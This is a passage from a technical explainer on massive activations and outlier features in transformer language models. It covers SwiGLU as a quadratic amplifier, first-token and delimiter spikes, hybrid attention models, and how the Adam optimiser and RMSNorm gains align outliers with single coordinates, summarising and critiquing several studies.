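$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

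The input now appears twice in every term, which makes the output a quadratic form. Any quadratic form splits into separate contributions along directions at right angles to one another. These are the eigenvectors $s_j$ of the symmetric part of $U_k$, and each has a strength, its eigenvalue $\lambda_j$:

$$y_k \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j \cdot x)^2$$

At the coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, so a single term is enough. Shangwen Sun and colleagues call its eigenvector $s$ the trigger direction. RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so if $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$, then $s \cdot x = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ and

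$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

(The preprint's last line appears to give $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ instead, which does not follow from the line before it.)

Take a width of 4,096 and an eigenvalue of 0.5. A token whose cosine with the trigger direction is 0.9 produces

$$0.5 \times 4{,}096 \times 0.81 \approx 1{,}659$$

while a token with a cosine of 0.05 produces about 5. The first token is 18 times better aligned, and squaring turns that into a 324-fold difference in output. A typical random direction in this space has a cosine of only about 1/64, which gives 0.5. The same weights can therefore write a massive activation at one token and almost nothing at the others, even though all the inputs have the same length.

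The approximation holds only on one side of the trigger direction. Its formula gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, but in the block itself, reversing the input makes the positive gate values negative, and SiLU then reduces them to nearly zero.

The high-gain coordinates in a step-up block share one trigger direction, which explains why they spike together. If two of them have eigenvalues $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$, their outputs have the ratio $\lambda_a/\lambda_b$, however closely the token aligns with that direction. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found nearly fixed ratios between these coordinates across spike tokens. The vectors of different spike tokens vary before the step-up block but point in nearly the same direction after it, because a few shared coordinates then make up most of their length.

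The weights give further evidence. Shangwen Sun and colleagues measured the size of each matrix $U_k$ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Llama 3 8B, the norms are unusually large at coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062, which also carry the massive activations. Norms this large occur only in step-up and step-down blocks. $U_k$ is computed from the weights alone, so these results don't depend on the choice of input text.

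Mao and colleagues found a much simpler trigger in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has a width of 2,048. They fed it sequences of five random tokens to rule out any effect of meaning, and traced the spike to the feed-forward part of the second block. At the first token, the input to that part was 8.807 at coordinate 894 and less than 2 in magnitude at every other coordinate. They report that this one coordinate controls whether the spike appears, and call it the massive activation gating channel. The two accounts agree if the trigger direction in this model lies mostly along coordinate 894. A value of 8.807 contributes about 78 to the squared term, while a value below 2 in magnitude contributes less than 4.

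SwiGLU is an efficient amplifier but not a necessary one, since models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained without it still developed spikes.

### Why almost any first token spikes

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested which tokens trigger the amplifier by placing every token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text and checking whether it became a spike token. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how many did not.

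| Model | Vocabulary | Spike in first position | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 99.65% | 113 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 99.65% | 111 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 99.77% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 98.4% | 2,477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 98.4% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 99.93% | 106 |
| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 99.93% | 112 |

The same tokens rarely produced massive activations in later positions, so position matters far more than meaning. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings are still close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them.

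Shangwen Sun and colleagues explain the effect of position through attention. Each token attends to itself and to earlier tokens, with weights that sum to 1. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it gives itself a weight of 1 in every head, whatever its content. Each head $i$ then just multiplies the token's normalised vector by two fixed matrices, and the whole attention block becomes one linear map:

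$$\text{attention output} = \sum_i W_O^{(i)} W_V^{(i)}\, x = M x$$

$M$ is the same for every text. On their account, it turns the first token's vector towards the trigger direction, and the step-up block then produces the massive activation.

This is probably not the whole explanation. At a later position, each head applies the same map to the tokens it attends to, and the token receives a weighted mixture of the results. If the maps turned almost every token towards the trigger direction, the mixture would point that way too, unless the heads attended mostly to tokens that contribute little in that direction. So something else must distinguish the first position, such as which tokens the heads attend to or the effect of the feed-forward blocks before the step-up block. The vocabulary probe shows that nearly every token spikes in first position, but it does not test what makes that position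 different.

Many models start every text with a special marker token, but the first token can spike without one, so the marker's embedding cannot be the only cause. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, which has no such marker, on questions, mathematics problems, logic puzzles and passages to continue, from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. The first token spiked at the same layer every time. Mao and colleagues also left out the marker in their random sequences.

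### Full stops and line breaks

Delimiters such as full stops and line breaks can spike later in a text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that this happens because the model processes them much like the first token. The learned gains in RMSNorm make a vector longer if its large entries fall on coordinates with large gains. Delimiter embeddings line up closely with the gains in the early attention blocks, so their normalized vectors are unusually long. In several heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, regardless of the words before it. A token that attends almost only to itself goes through nearly the same linear map as a first token, so it ends up near the same trigger direction.

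The account does not fully explain why only the first full stop or line break spikes in LLaMA2-7B. A second full stop starts with the same embedding, so it should align with the gains equally well. If delimiters attend to themselves whatever comes before, it should spike too. An earlier full stop presumably changes the attention pattern, but the argument from embeddings does not explain how.

### The Massive Emergence Layer

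Shi and colleagues make the stronger claim that massive activations emerge in a single layer of each model, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. Across ten models, they place it at layer 2 in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, at layer 4 or 5 in three Qwen2.5 models, at layer 6 or 7 in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and at layer 7 in two Qwen3 models.

Shi and colleagues' main example is Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the normalisation in front of the feed-forward block gives the first token's vector about the same length as the others. At layer 7, the first token's normalised vector is much longer. They found that more of its squared length falls on the coordinates with the largest gains than for other tokens. The feed-forward block then amplifies the first token more than in any other layer.

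This mostly agrees with the quadratic account, whose formula combines Shi and colleagues' two steps into one. The derivation above absorbs the gains into the weights, so a coordinate with a large gain counts for more in the trigger direction.

They also tested the two components by removing each in turn. Without the normalisation before the feed-forward block, the spike still appeared and lasted, but it was much smaller. They conclude that normalisation sets the size of the spike. But this test removes both the gains and the division by the vector's size, so it does not separate their effects. The division alone could affect the spike's size, because halving the length of the input to a quadratic amplifier cuts the output to a quarter, even with the gains unchanged.

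When Shi and colleagues removed the feed-forward block, the first token still developed a massive activation in the middle layers, which then faded with depth. They take this to mean that the feed-forward block both generates and sustains the spike. But a spike formed without that block, so other blocks must be able to write one. Later blocks must also have caused the fading by writing values of the opposite sign. The result is more consistent with one or a few early blocks producing the spike than with a single layer being indispensable.

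The idea that massive activations emerge at a single layer also fits some model families less well than others. In Qwen3, the first token's normalised vector peaks sharply at the emergence layer, but in Llama 3.1 and Mistral it keeps growing afterwards. Shi and colleagues give layer 6 as the emergence layer for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 for the instruction-tuned version. In such models, the choice of layer may depend partly on how large a jump must be to count as emergence.

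### Very large single weights

Other research traces massive activations to individual weights. Shangwen Sun and colleagues credit Mengxia Yu and colleagues (2024) with finding that "super weights", a few exceptional weights, can induce massive activations. Shi and colleagues cite work by Oh and colleagues that attributes massive activations to large feed-forward weights.

The formula for $y_k$ shows how one weight could have so much influence. If a single neuron $i$ has both a very large value $z_i$ and a large outgoing weight $w_{ki}$, its term outweighs the rest of the sum:

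$$y_k \approx w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)$$

If that neuron's two weight vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ also point the same way, their shared direction is the trigger direction and the eigenvalue is $w_{ki}\lVert g_i\rVert\lVert u_i\rVert$. A super weight is then a special case of the quadratic amplifier in which one neuron produces nearly all of the spike. Setting $w_{ki}$ to zero would remove the spike, but if many neurons contribute, zeroing any single weight would not.

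*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) measures how far the largest values in each feed-forward block exceed the typical value there, using 100 prompts on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with 24 layers. In most layers the average ratio was between 5 and 10, but it was 40.6 in layer 2, 52.0 in layer 3 and 49.5 in layer 21. Single prompts produced ratios of up to 233. Two of the three peaks are near the start of the model, although the paper describes them as mid-to-late. Step-up and step-down blocks should produce one group of peaks near the start and another near the end. These figures show where the inputs to a super weight could be large, but they don't show that any particular weight causes the spike. Testing that would require changing the weight.

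### Spikes in hybrid models

In ordinary transformers, every layer uses full attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of fixed size instead, but it is worse at recalling details. Many recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, are hybrids that use linear attention in most layers and full attention in a few.

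In hybrid models, which combine linear-attention and full-attention layers, massive activations tend to peak just before a full-attention layer. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied five kinds of linear attention in models of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with one full-attention layer in every twelve. For each text, they picked the token that drew the most attention and recorded its largest value after each layer. That value peaked in the layer just before full attention in 99.4 to 100 percent of cases.

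The values fall again after full attention, and the peaks are more prominent at the chosen tokens than at comparison tokens. This is evidence against a stream that just grows with depth, which would also score well on this measure because the last layer before full attention would hold the largest value. The best evidence comes from 24-layer models that Su and colleagues trained from scratch, each with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late depth. The spike formed just before that layer each time, so its depth in these models depends on the position of full attention. In the model with full attention at layer 12, the spike was already visible after a billion training tokens.

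Su and colleagues tracked a spike in one coordinate of a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid model. Layer 11 writes the large value. In layer 12, the full-attention layer, later tokens attend disproportionately to the token with the spike, and an update of the opposite sign cancels most of the value. The spike rises and falls as it does in LLaMA2-7B, but over two layers instead of nearly thirty.

When full attention is more frequent, the spikes join up into plateaus. Su and colleagues measured this with a retention score, which compares the value in the linear layers between two spikes with the smaller spike. Scores ranged from 5 to 47 percent with full attention in every twelfth layer, from 27 to 83 percent with it in every sixth, and from 78 to almost 100 percent with it in every third. When full attention is evenly spaced in every third layer, the score covers only one layer between each pair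 of spikes, so a high score shows only that the value persisted across a very short gap.

Even so, the trend suggests a reason for the long plateau in ordinary transformers. If the model uses the spike in full attention and every layer has full attention, the model would have to write the spike again immediately after cancelling it. Su and colleagues describe the isolated spikes, the plateaus and the constant spikes of ordinary transformers as a continuum that depends on when the model cancels the spike. They traced the cancellation at a fixed coordinate only for an isolated spike, and say the plateaus are consistent with the same cancellation happening later.

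They found the same arrangement in 12 public models from four families, with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. The positions of the spikes were much more stable than their sizes, which did not rise steadily with parameter count in Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5's full-attention layers have output gates, which scale each layer's output according to the input. In the models that Su and colleagues trained, such gates made the spikes much smaller but did not remove them. This effect probably helps explain why Qwen3.5 had such low peaks in the survey by Chen and colleagues.

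Hybrid models also depend on their spikes. Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest values to zero before every full-attention layer in six trained models. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. Accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 66.8 percent on PIQA, a commonsense test, but from 36.9 to 4.3 percent on the hardest-hit task, which requires finding a fact hidden in a long text. In further checks on two of the models, deleting four random values had little effect, while replacing the spikes with average values still reduced retrieval accuracy. Much of the loss also remained when they held the divisor in RMSNorm at its original value, so the change in rescaling did not cause all of it.

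Making the spikes last longer instead improved retrieval. Su and colleagues ran each text normally to record the spikes, then ran it again and kept those coordinates high in the linear layers in between. Without any retraining, average accuracy on four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3 to 37.1 percent, and accuracy on one of them, SQuAD, rose from 37.8 to 42.2 percent. In these models, at least, longer-lasting spikes do not seem to interfere with retrieval.

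## Why do outliers fall on single coordinates?

Outliers probably fall on single coordinates because of the training method, not because the model's computation requires it. The usual optimiser, Adam, gives each weight its own step size, so training treats the coordinates differently from other directions. Replacing Adam removes much of the alignment in small models, though sometimes other changes are needed too. The optimiser's effect on alignment doesn't explain why a model has a large feature in the first place. A feed-forward amplifier could write its output along any direction, so a feature's size and its alignment with a coordinate need separate explanations.

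### The rotation argument

Suppose that we rotate the whole residual stream, replacing every vector $h$ with $Rh$, where $R$ preserves lengths and angles. We then replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^\top$, and every matrix $V$ that writes to it (including the embedding) with $RV$. The rotations cancel at each read and carry through at each write:

$$(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh, \qquad Rh + (RV)z = R(h + Vz)$$

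Every block does the same computation as before, so the predictions don't change. But a spike of 2,622 at one coordinate of LLaMA2-7B would spread over all 4,096 coordinates, with a typical magnitude of about $2{,}622/\sqrt{4{,}096} \approx 41$ at each. The model's function therefore doesn't depend on the spike being at a single coordinate.

The argument is exact for RMSNorm without learned gains, because rotating a vector does not change its root-mean-square size. It does not hold directly when each coordinate has its own gain, because scaling the coordinates and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. In a trained pre-norm model, we can fix this by multiplying the gains into the next matrix before rotating. During training, however, each gain is a parameter tied to one coordinate, which breaks the rotational symmetry. BERT breaks it more thoroughly because its gains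 multiply the stream itself, and no later matrix can absorb them.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument by rotating the residual stream of trained models, which removes the outliers without changing the output. It then converts the models to 4-bit arithmetic.

### The kurtosis test

If coordinates have no special role, researchers say that the stream has no privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed a test for this that needs no threshold. In a space with many dimensions, the entries of a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution. A sum of features along random directions should look normal too, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. For entries with a mean near zero, kurtosis is

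$$\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2\right)^2}$$

Consider a vector of 1,000 entries in which one entry is 100 and the others are normal draws with a standard deviation of 1. The mean square is about 11 and the mean fourth power about 100,003, so the kurtosis is

$$\frac{100{,}003}{11^2} \approx 826$$

A random rotation doesn't change the vector's length, so the mean square is still 11. The large entry now contributes about 3 to each coordinate, and the entries look like normal draws with a standard deviation of 3.3. The mean fourth power falls to about 363, so the kurtosis falls to $363/121 = 3$. The largest entry is now around 11.

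The rotation changes the large feature's direction but not its strength, so a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out large features. Elhage and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out a privileged basis either, because the features' own activations might be normally distributed.

High kurtosis values also need care, because kurtosis can't exceed the number of entries. If the large entry in the example rises from 100 to 1,000, the kurtosis rises only from 826 to 998. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, similarly derive that once one entry dominates, kurtosis grows roughly in proportion to width. In the GPT-2-style models they trained, first-token kurtosis rose from 314 at a width of 512 to 1,657 at a width of 2,048. Most of this 5.3-fold rise reflects the fourfold increase in width. The average peak at that token grew about 31-fold, from 1,856 to 56,798, but kurtosis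 barely reflects this growth.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude at some point in a test batch. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

LayerNorm was the first suspected cause, because its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each coordinate depend on the choice of coordinates. But a model that instead used a version of RMSNorm with a single learned scale for the whole vector performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

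Rounding error was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features at separate coordinates. If so, rotating the trained model should damage it. Elhage and colleagues rotated the RMSNorm model and found that its loss changed by less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

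They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation for every read and write, and the other used a different rotation for each. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of both residual streams was almost exactly 3.

In the shared-rotation model, the outliers reappeared at full strength in the coordinates the blocks computed in, so the stream must also have contained large features, along directions not aligned with its coordinate axes. With independent rotations, the blocks' inputs had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Strong outliers seem to require many layers that work in the same coordinates.

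These results suggest that the cause is something that acts on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. Elhage and colleagues tentatively named Adam as the cause because it was the strongest remaining influence of this kind that they knew of, but they did not test another optimiser.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises) and a running average $v$ of its square. It changes the weight by

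$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives weights with small gradients relatively large steps.

Suppose that two weights have a steady gradient of (1, 0.01). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the first moves 100 times as far as the second. Adam moves both by about the learning rate, $\eta$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (0.71, −0.70), and Adam takes steps of about $\eta$ along both new axes. In the original axes, these steps move the first weight by about $1.41\eta$ and the second not at all. Rotating the axes therefore changes Adam's path but not SGD's.

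Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared Adam with SGD plus momentum on a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive, but it comes from one very small model, and they leave open how Adam makes features line up with coordinates.

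### OrthoAdam

Kaul and colleagues designed the optimiser OrthoAdam to keep Adam's speed without its dependence on coordinates. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. Each parameter matrix or vector has its own rotation.

The experiments combined OrthoAdam with a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. All the models in the table have about 130 million parameters and use a single scale in their normalisation.

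| Model | Softmax | Optimiser | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ordinary | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| GPT-2 | modified | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-2 | ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| GPT-2 | modified | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2 | ordinary | Adam | 435.0 | 170.0 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 | modified | Adam | 208.2 | 181.2 | 17.2 |
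| Llama 2 | ordinary | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 | modified | OrthoAdam | 4.2 | 6.9 | 17.3 |

With both changes, a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model had a kurtosis of 3.1 at the first token and 3.0 elsewhere. Its perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary version, so the coordinate-aligned outliers were not necessary for good predictions.

Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention to the first token and outliers across all tokens are unrelated problems with separate fixes. The GPT-2 results mostly support this, because OrthoAdam alone removes most of the kurtosis at later tokens. The Llama 2 results do not support it, because neither fix alone lowers kurtosis at later tokens, but the two together reduce it from 170.0 to 6.9.

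The first token is also a problem for the claim that Adam is the main cause. With OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, the first token's kurtosis is still 446 in a GPT-2 model with 768 coordinates, so its massive activations must sit on very few coordinates. Softmax acts on attention scores, not on the stream's coordinates, so by the rotation argument it can't favour any one coordinate, and OrthoAdam's random rotations shouldn't either. The alignment of the first token's spike in these models remains unexplained.

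In separate, shorter runs of a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, Kaul and colleagues varied one component at a time. With the modified softmax and a single normalisation scale, kurtosis was 140.0 under Adam and 3.0 under OrthoAdam. Under SGD with momentum, it was 5.0 after eight times as much training. But when they restored a separate gain for each coordinate, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose to 380.9 with RMSNorm and 188.4 with LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues had found that outliers persist under Adam without these gains. Together, the results suggest that either Adam or the gains can align outliers with single coordinates without the other.

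The large features also shrank, which a change of direction alone would not cause. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average peak at the first token fell from 56,798 to 182. If the two changes had only spread the same feature evenly over 2,048 coordinates, each entry would still have been around $56{,}798/\sqrt{2{,}048} \approx 1{,}255$. The modified softmax probably caused much of the reduction, because in the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 it cut the first-token peak from 7,018 to 1,134 without OrthoAdam, while OrthoAdam alone cut it only to 4,285.

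### Similar token vectors and large features

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) approached the problem through signal propagation, the study of how similar the vectors for different inputs are at each layer. A layer that gives every token nearly the same vector has lost most of the information that distinguishes the tokens. They call the extreme case rank collapse.

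They also define kurtosis differently. They compute the root-mean-square size of each coordinate across all tokens, then apply the kurtosis formula to those sizes. The result ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to the width $d$, so it isn't comparable with the figures above. It also can't distinguish outlier dimensions from massive activations. If a coordinate has a value of 2,600 at one of 2,048 tokens and negligible values at the rest, its root-mean-square size is the same as if it had a value of about 57 at every token.

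Let $X$ be a table with $n$ tokens as rows and $d$ coordinates as columns, scaled to a mean square of 1. He and colleagues show that

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are. For normalised vectors, it is $nd^2$ if they are all at right angles to each other and $n^2d^2$ if they are identical. As the vectors become more similar, the left side must also grow, through higher kurtosis, stronger correlations between coordinates, or both.

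He et al. acknowledge that this is not a full proof, because the correlations could account for the whole increase. For example, if every entry in the table is 1, the tokens have collapsed completely, but the kurtosis is 1 and there are no outliers. The identity therefore helps explain why a large component might appear in many tokens, but not why it lies on one coordinate.

Under Adam, high kurtosis and similar token vectors tended to occur together. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis, which peaked above 1,000, also had the most similar token vectors, with an average similarity that peaked above 0.8. The two measures rose and fell together during training. He et al. also found that the link depended on whether the optimiser scaled each weight separately. This is consistent with the idea that similarity between tokens explains the large component,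 while the optimiser explains why it aligns with a single coordinate.

### Learning rate, optimiser and the Outlier Protected block

Lower learning rates reduced outliers in He and colleagues' experiments. In one case, cutting the maximum rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced them without slowing learning. Raising $\epsilon$, the constant in the denominator of Adam's update, also reduced outliers, because a larger $\epsilon$ makes step sizes depend less on each weight's gradient history. In a 7-billion-parameter model, however, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ slowed learning considerably.

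They also tested SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam's rule after rotating the weights into coordinates learned from the gradients. SOAP greatly reduced outliers in a 130-million-parameter pre-norm model without trainable gains. A similarly rotated version of AdaFactor, another optimiser with per-weight scaling, did the same.

Their Outlier Protected block removes the usual normalisation layers, shrinks what each block adds to the stream, and normalises the queries and keys inside attention to keep training stable. At 1.2 billion parameters, its perplexity was 13.9, matching an ordinary pre-norm model's. In short runs at 7 billion parameters, the two had similar loss, but average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the pre-norm model and stayed below 10 with the new block.

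He and colleagues then trained versions of OPT-125m and converted their weights and activations to 8-bit integers.

| Block | Training | Kurtosis | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | Adam, default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Pre-norm | Adam, no dropout, higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Pre-norm | SOAP, no dropout, higher learning rate | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
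| Outlier Protected | Adam, no dropout, higher learning rate | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP, no dropout, higher learning rate | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The main comparison, 63.4 against 14.87, changes the block, the optimiser, the dropout and the learning rate at once. The 63.4 also has a standard deviation of 50.1 across three conversions of the same model. The last four rows are a fairer comparison because they share a dropout and learning rate. Changing either the optimiser or the block removes most of the 8-bit damage, and changing both removes nearly all of it.

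Lower kurtosis did not always mean less of this damage. When He and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ in the pre-norm model, kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 43.6, but 8-bit perplexity rose from 59.0 to 216.2. SOAP did not always remove outliers. In a third design, which used gated attention, kurtosis was still 16.7 with SOAP, compared with 28.8 with Adam.

Some later work replaces Adam with Muon, which computes each update from a whole weight matrix instead of scaling each weight's update separately. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared the two in fine-tuning and found lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four benchmarks. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, the best-known large example, also changes the normalisation and the embedding, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that researchers still need to separate the optimiser's effect from the effects of those changes.

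### Large singular values

Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, offer an explanation based on the weights. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which detects one input direction $v_r$, multiplies the signal by a singular value $\sigma_r$ and writes it along an output direction $u_r$. The output at coordinate $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_{ir}\,(v_r \cdot x)$$

Chavan and colleagues measured how much of the largest activation came from the component with the largest singular value. They compared three image encoders with the same architecture, from the lightly trained CLIP to the more heavily trained SigLIP2. In the fifth layer, that component's share was 5 percent in CLIP and 93 percent in SigLIP2, and the largest singular value rose from 3.06 to 10.8. The three models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training.

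Selective spectral decay penalises the largest singular values of affected layers during fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered the peak activation in the ninth layer of SigLIP2 from 1,166 to 615, and accuracy at full precision stayed at 85.0 percent. Fine-tuning with Muon helped much less, which suggests that changing the optimiser does little to reduce outliers once they have formed.

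A matrix's singular values can explain why an activation is large but not why it falls on one coordinate, because rotating the matrix's outputs doesn't change them. In the formula, alignment with coordinate $i$ depends on $u_{ir}$. If the output direction is spread over many coordinates, even a large $\sigma_r$ adds only a little to each. The evidence is also indirect for the residual stream of language models, because Chavan and colleagues measured the outputs of feed-forward layers in vision models.

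### Do ordinary features line up with coordinates too?

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether coordinates carry meaning more generally. They gave the same 627 sentences to 12 language models. For each coordinate in one model, they found the best-correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. If coordinates were arbitrary, randomly rotating one model's activations first would make no difference.

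The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original coordinates had the higher correlation in all 12 model pairs. The best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find gave a far higher correlation than either, so most of the shared structure lies along other directions. They found the same pattern when they compared coordinates with brain recordings and with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness.

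The massive activations at the first token can't explain this result, because De Varda and colleagues excluded that token, along with final punctuation and special tokens. Ordinary features therefore also seem to align slightly with single coordinates. They name the Adam optimizer as a possible cause but did not test it.

In Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the advantage of the original coordinates rose from near zero before training to about 0.014 by the end, with the largest increase after roughly 60 billion tokens. Outliers begin to form early in training, so this weaker alignment may develop separately from them. De Varda and colleagues also found that a linear readout of a linguistic feature relies on fewer coordinates in the original basis than after a random rotation. They suggest that this could reduce interference between features, but they did not measure interference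 directly.

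## What does a large feature do to the other features at its own token?

A large feature shrinks every other feature at its token by the same factor, because RMSNorm divides the whole vector by its root-mean-square size, which the large feature dominates. This happens even when the features' directions are at right angles. Models seem to use the shrinking to control how strongly a block responds and to adjust how confident a prediction is, which means that much of it does not count as interference. There is weaker evidence that models can't train well without it.

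### How much the other features shrink

Take a vector of 4,096 entries, all of size 1, and raise one entry to $a$. Its root-mean-square size becomes

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{4{,}095 + a^2}{4{,}096}}$$

and RMSNorm, leaving out the learned gains, divides every entry by $r$.

| Large entry before | $r$ | Large entry after | Each other entry after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 19.1 | 0.955 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 45.3 | 0.707 |
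| 200 | 3.28 | 61.0 | 0.305 |
| 2,000 | 31.3 | 63.97 | 0.032 |

The effect becomes serious when the large entry is around $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$ times the ordinary size and accounts for half of the vector's squared length. An outlier dimension 20 times the ordinary size shrinks the others by only 4.5 percent. Six such dimensions, the number that Dettmers and colleagues found in a 6.7-billion-parameter model, would shrink them by 21 percent.

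The derivative shows how the effect works for small changes. Writing $y_i = h_i/r$ for the normalised entries and $d$ for the width,

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_j} = \frac{1}{r}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{y_i\,y_j}{d}\right)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. For two different coordinates, only the second term remains. Dividing it by $y_i$ gives the relative change in entry $i$, which is $-y_j/(dr)$. This doesn't depend on $i$, so every other entry changes by the same percentage. In the first row of the table, raising the large entry from 20 to 21 shrinks each of the others by about 0.45 percent.

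The same holds for features along arbitrary directions. If feature $u$ has strength $a$, feature $v$ has strength $b$, and the two are at right angles, a block that reads along $u$ gets $a/r$, and $r$ grows with $b$. This interference is multiplicative, so it has no effect on an absent feature, and it does not depend on the angle between the features. Additive interference, $b\,(u \cdot v)$, is zero when the features are at right angles, but otherwise it can make an absent feature look present.

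Multiplicative shrinking also keeps the ratios between the other features the same, so a linear block would give the same output at a smaller size, but feed-forward blocks are not linear. Near zero, SiLU roughly halves its input, so each SwiGLU neuron multiplies two small numbers. If both numbers shrink 31-fold, as in the last row of the table, their product shrinks almost 1,000-fold. A feed-forward block therefore barely responds to ordinary features at a token with a massive activation, unless its weights amplify those features strongly.

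### Outlier-driven rescaling

Qiu and colleagues argue that this shrinking is the purpose of the outliers. They call outlier dimensions "residual sinks" and use the term "outlier-driven rescaling" for the way an outlier and a normalisation step together change the size of everything else. They apply the idea to RMSNorm and to softmax, the normalisation inside attention, where the outliers are attention sinks.

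Part of their evidence comes from the learned gains. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 is large at all tokens. Most of the RMSNorm gains are close to 1, but the gain at coordinate 304 is far from 1 in every layer and falls as low as 0.004. The coordinate therefore contributes fully to RMSNorm's divisor, but the gain then almost removes it from the block's input.

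The small gain matters because RMSNorm without gains always produces a vector of the same length. An outlier could then only take a larger share of that length. With a small gain at the outlier's coordinate, the total length can fall. Let $\rho$ be the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, let $g_{\max}$ be the largest gain, and let the outlier's own gain be at most $\epsilon\,g_{\max}$. Qiu and colleagues prove that the output's root-mean-square size is at most

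$$g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-\rho^2) + \epsilon^2\rho^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.004$, an outlier that accounts for half of the squared length limits the output to 0.71 of $g_{\max}$, and one that accounts for 99 percent limits it to 0.10. A model could therefore use one coordinate to control the scale of everything the next block reads.

### Is the rescaling essential?

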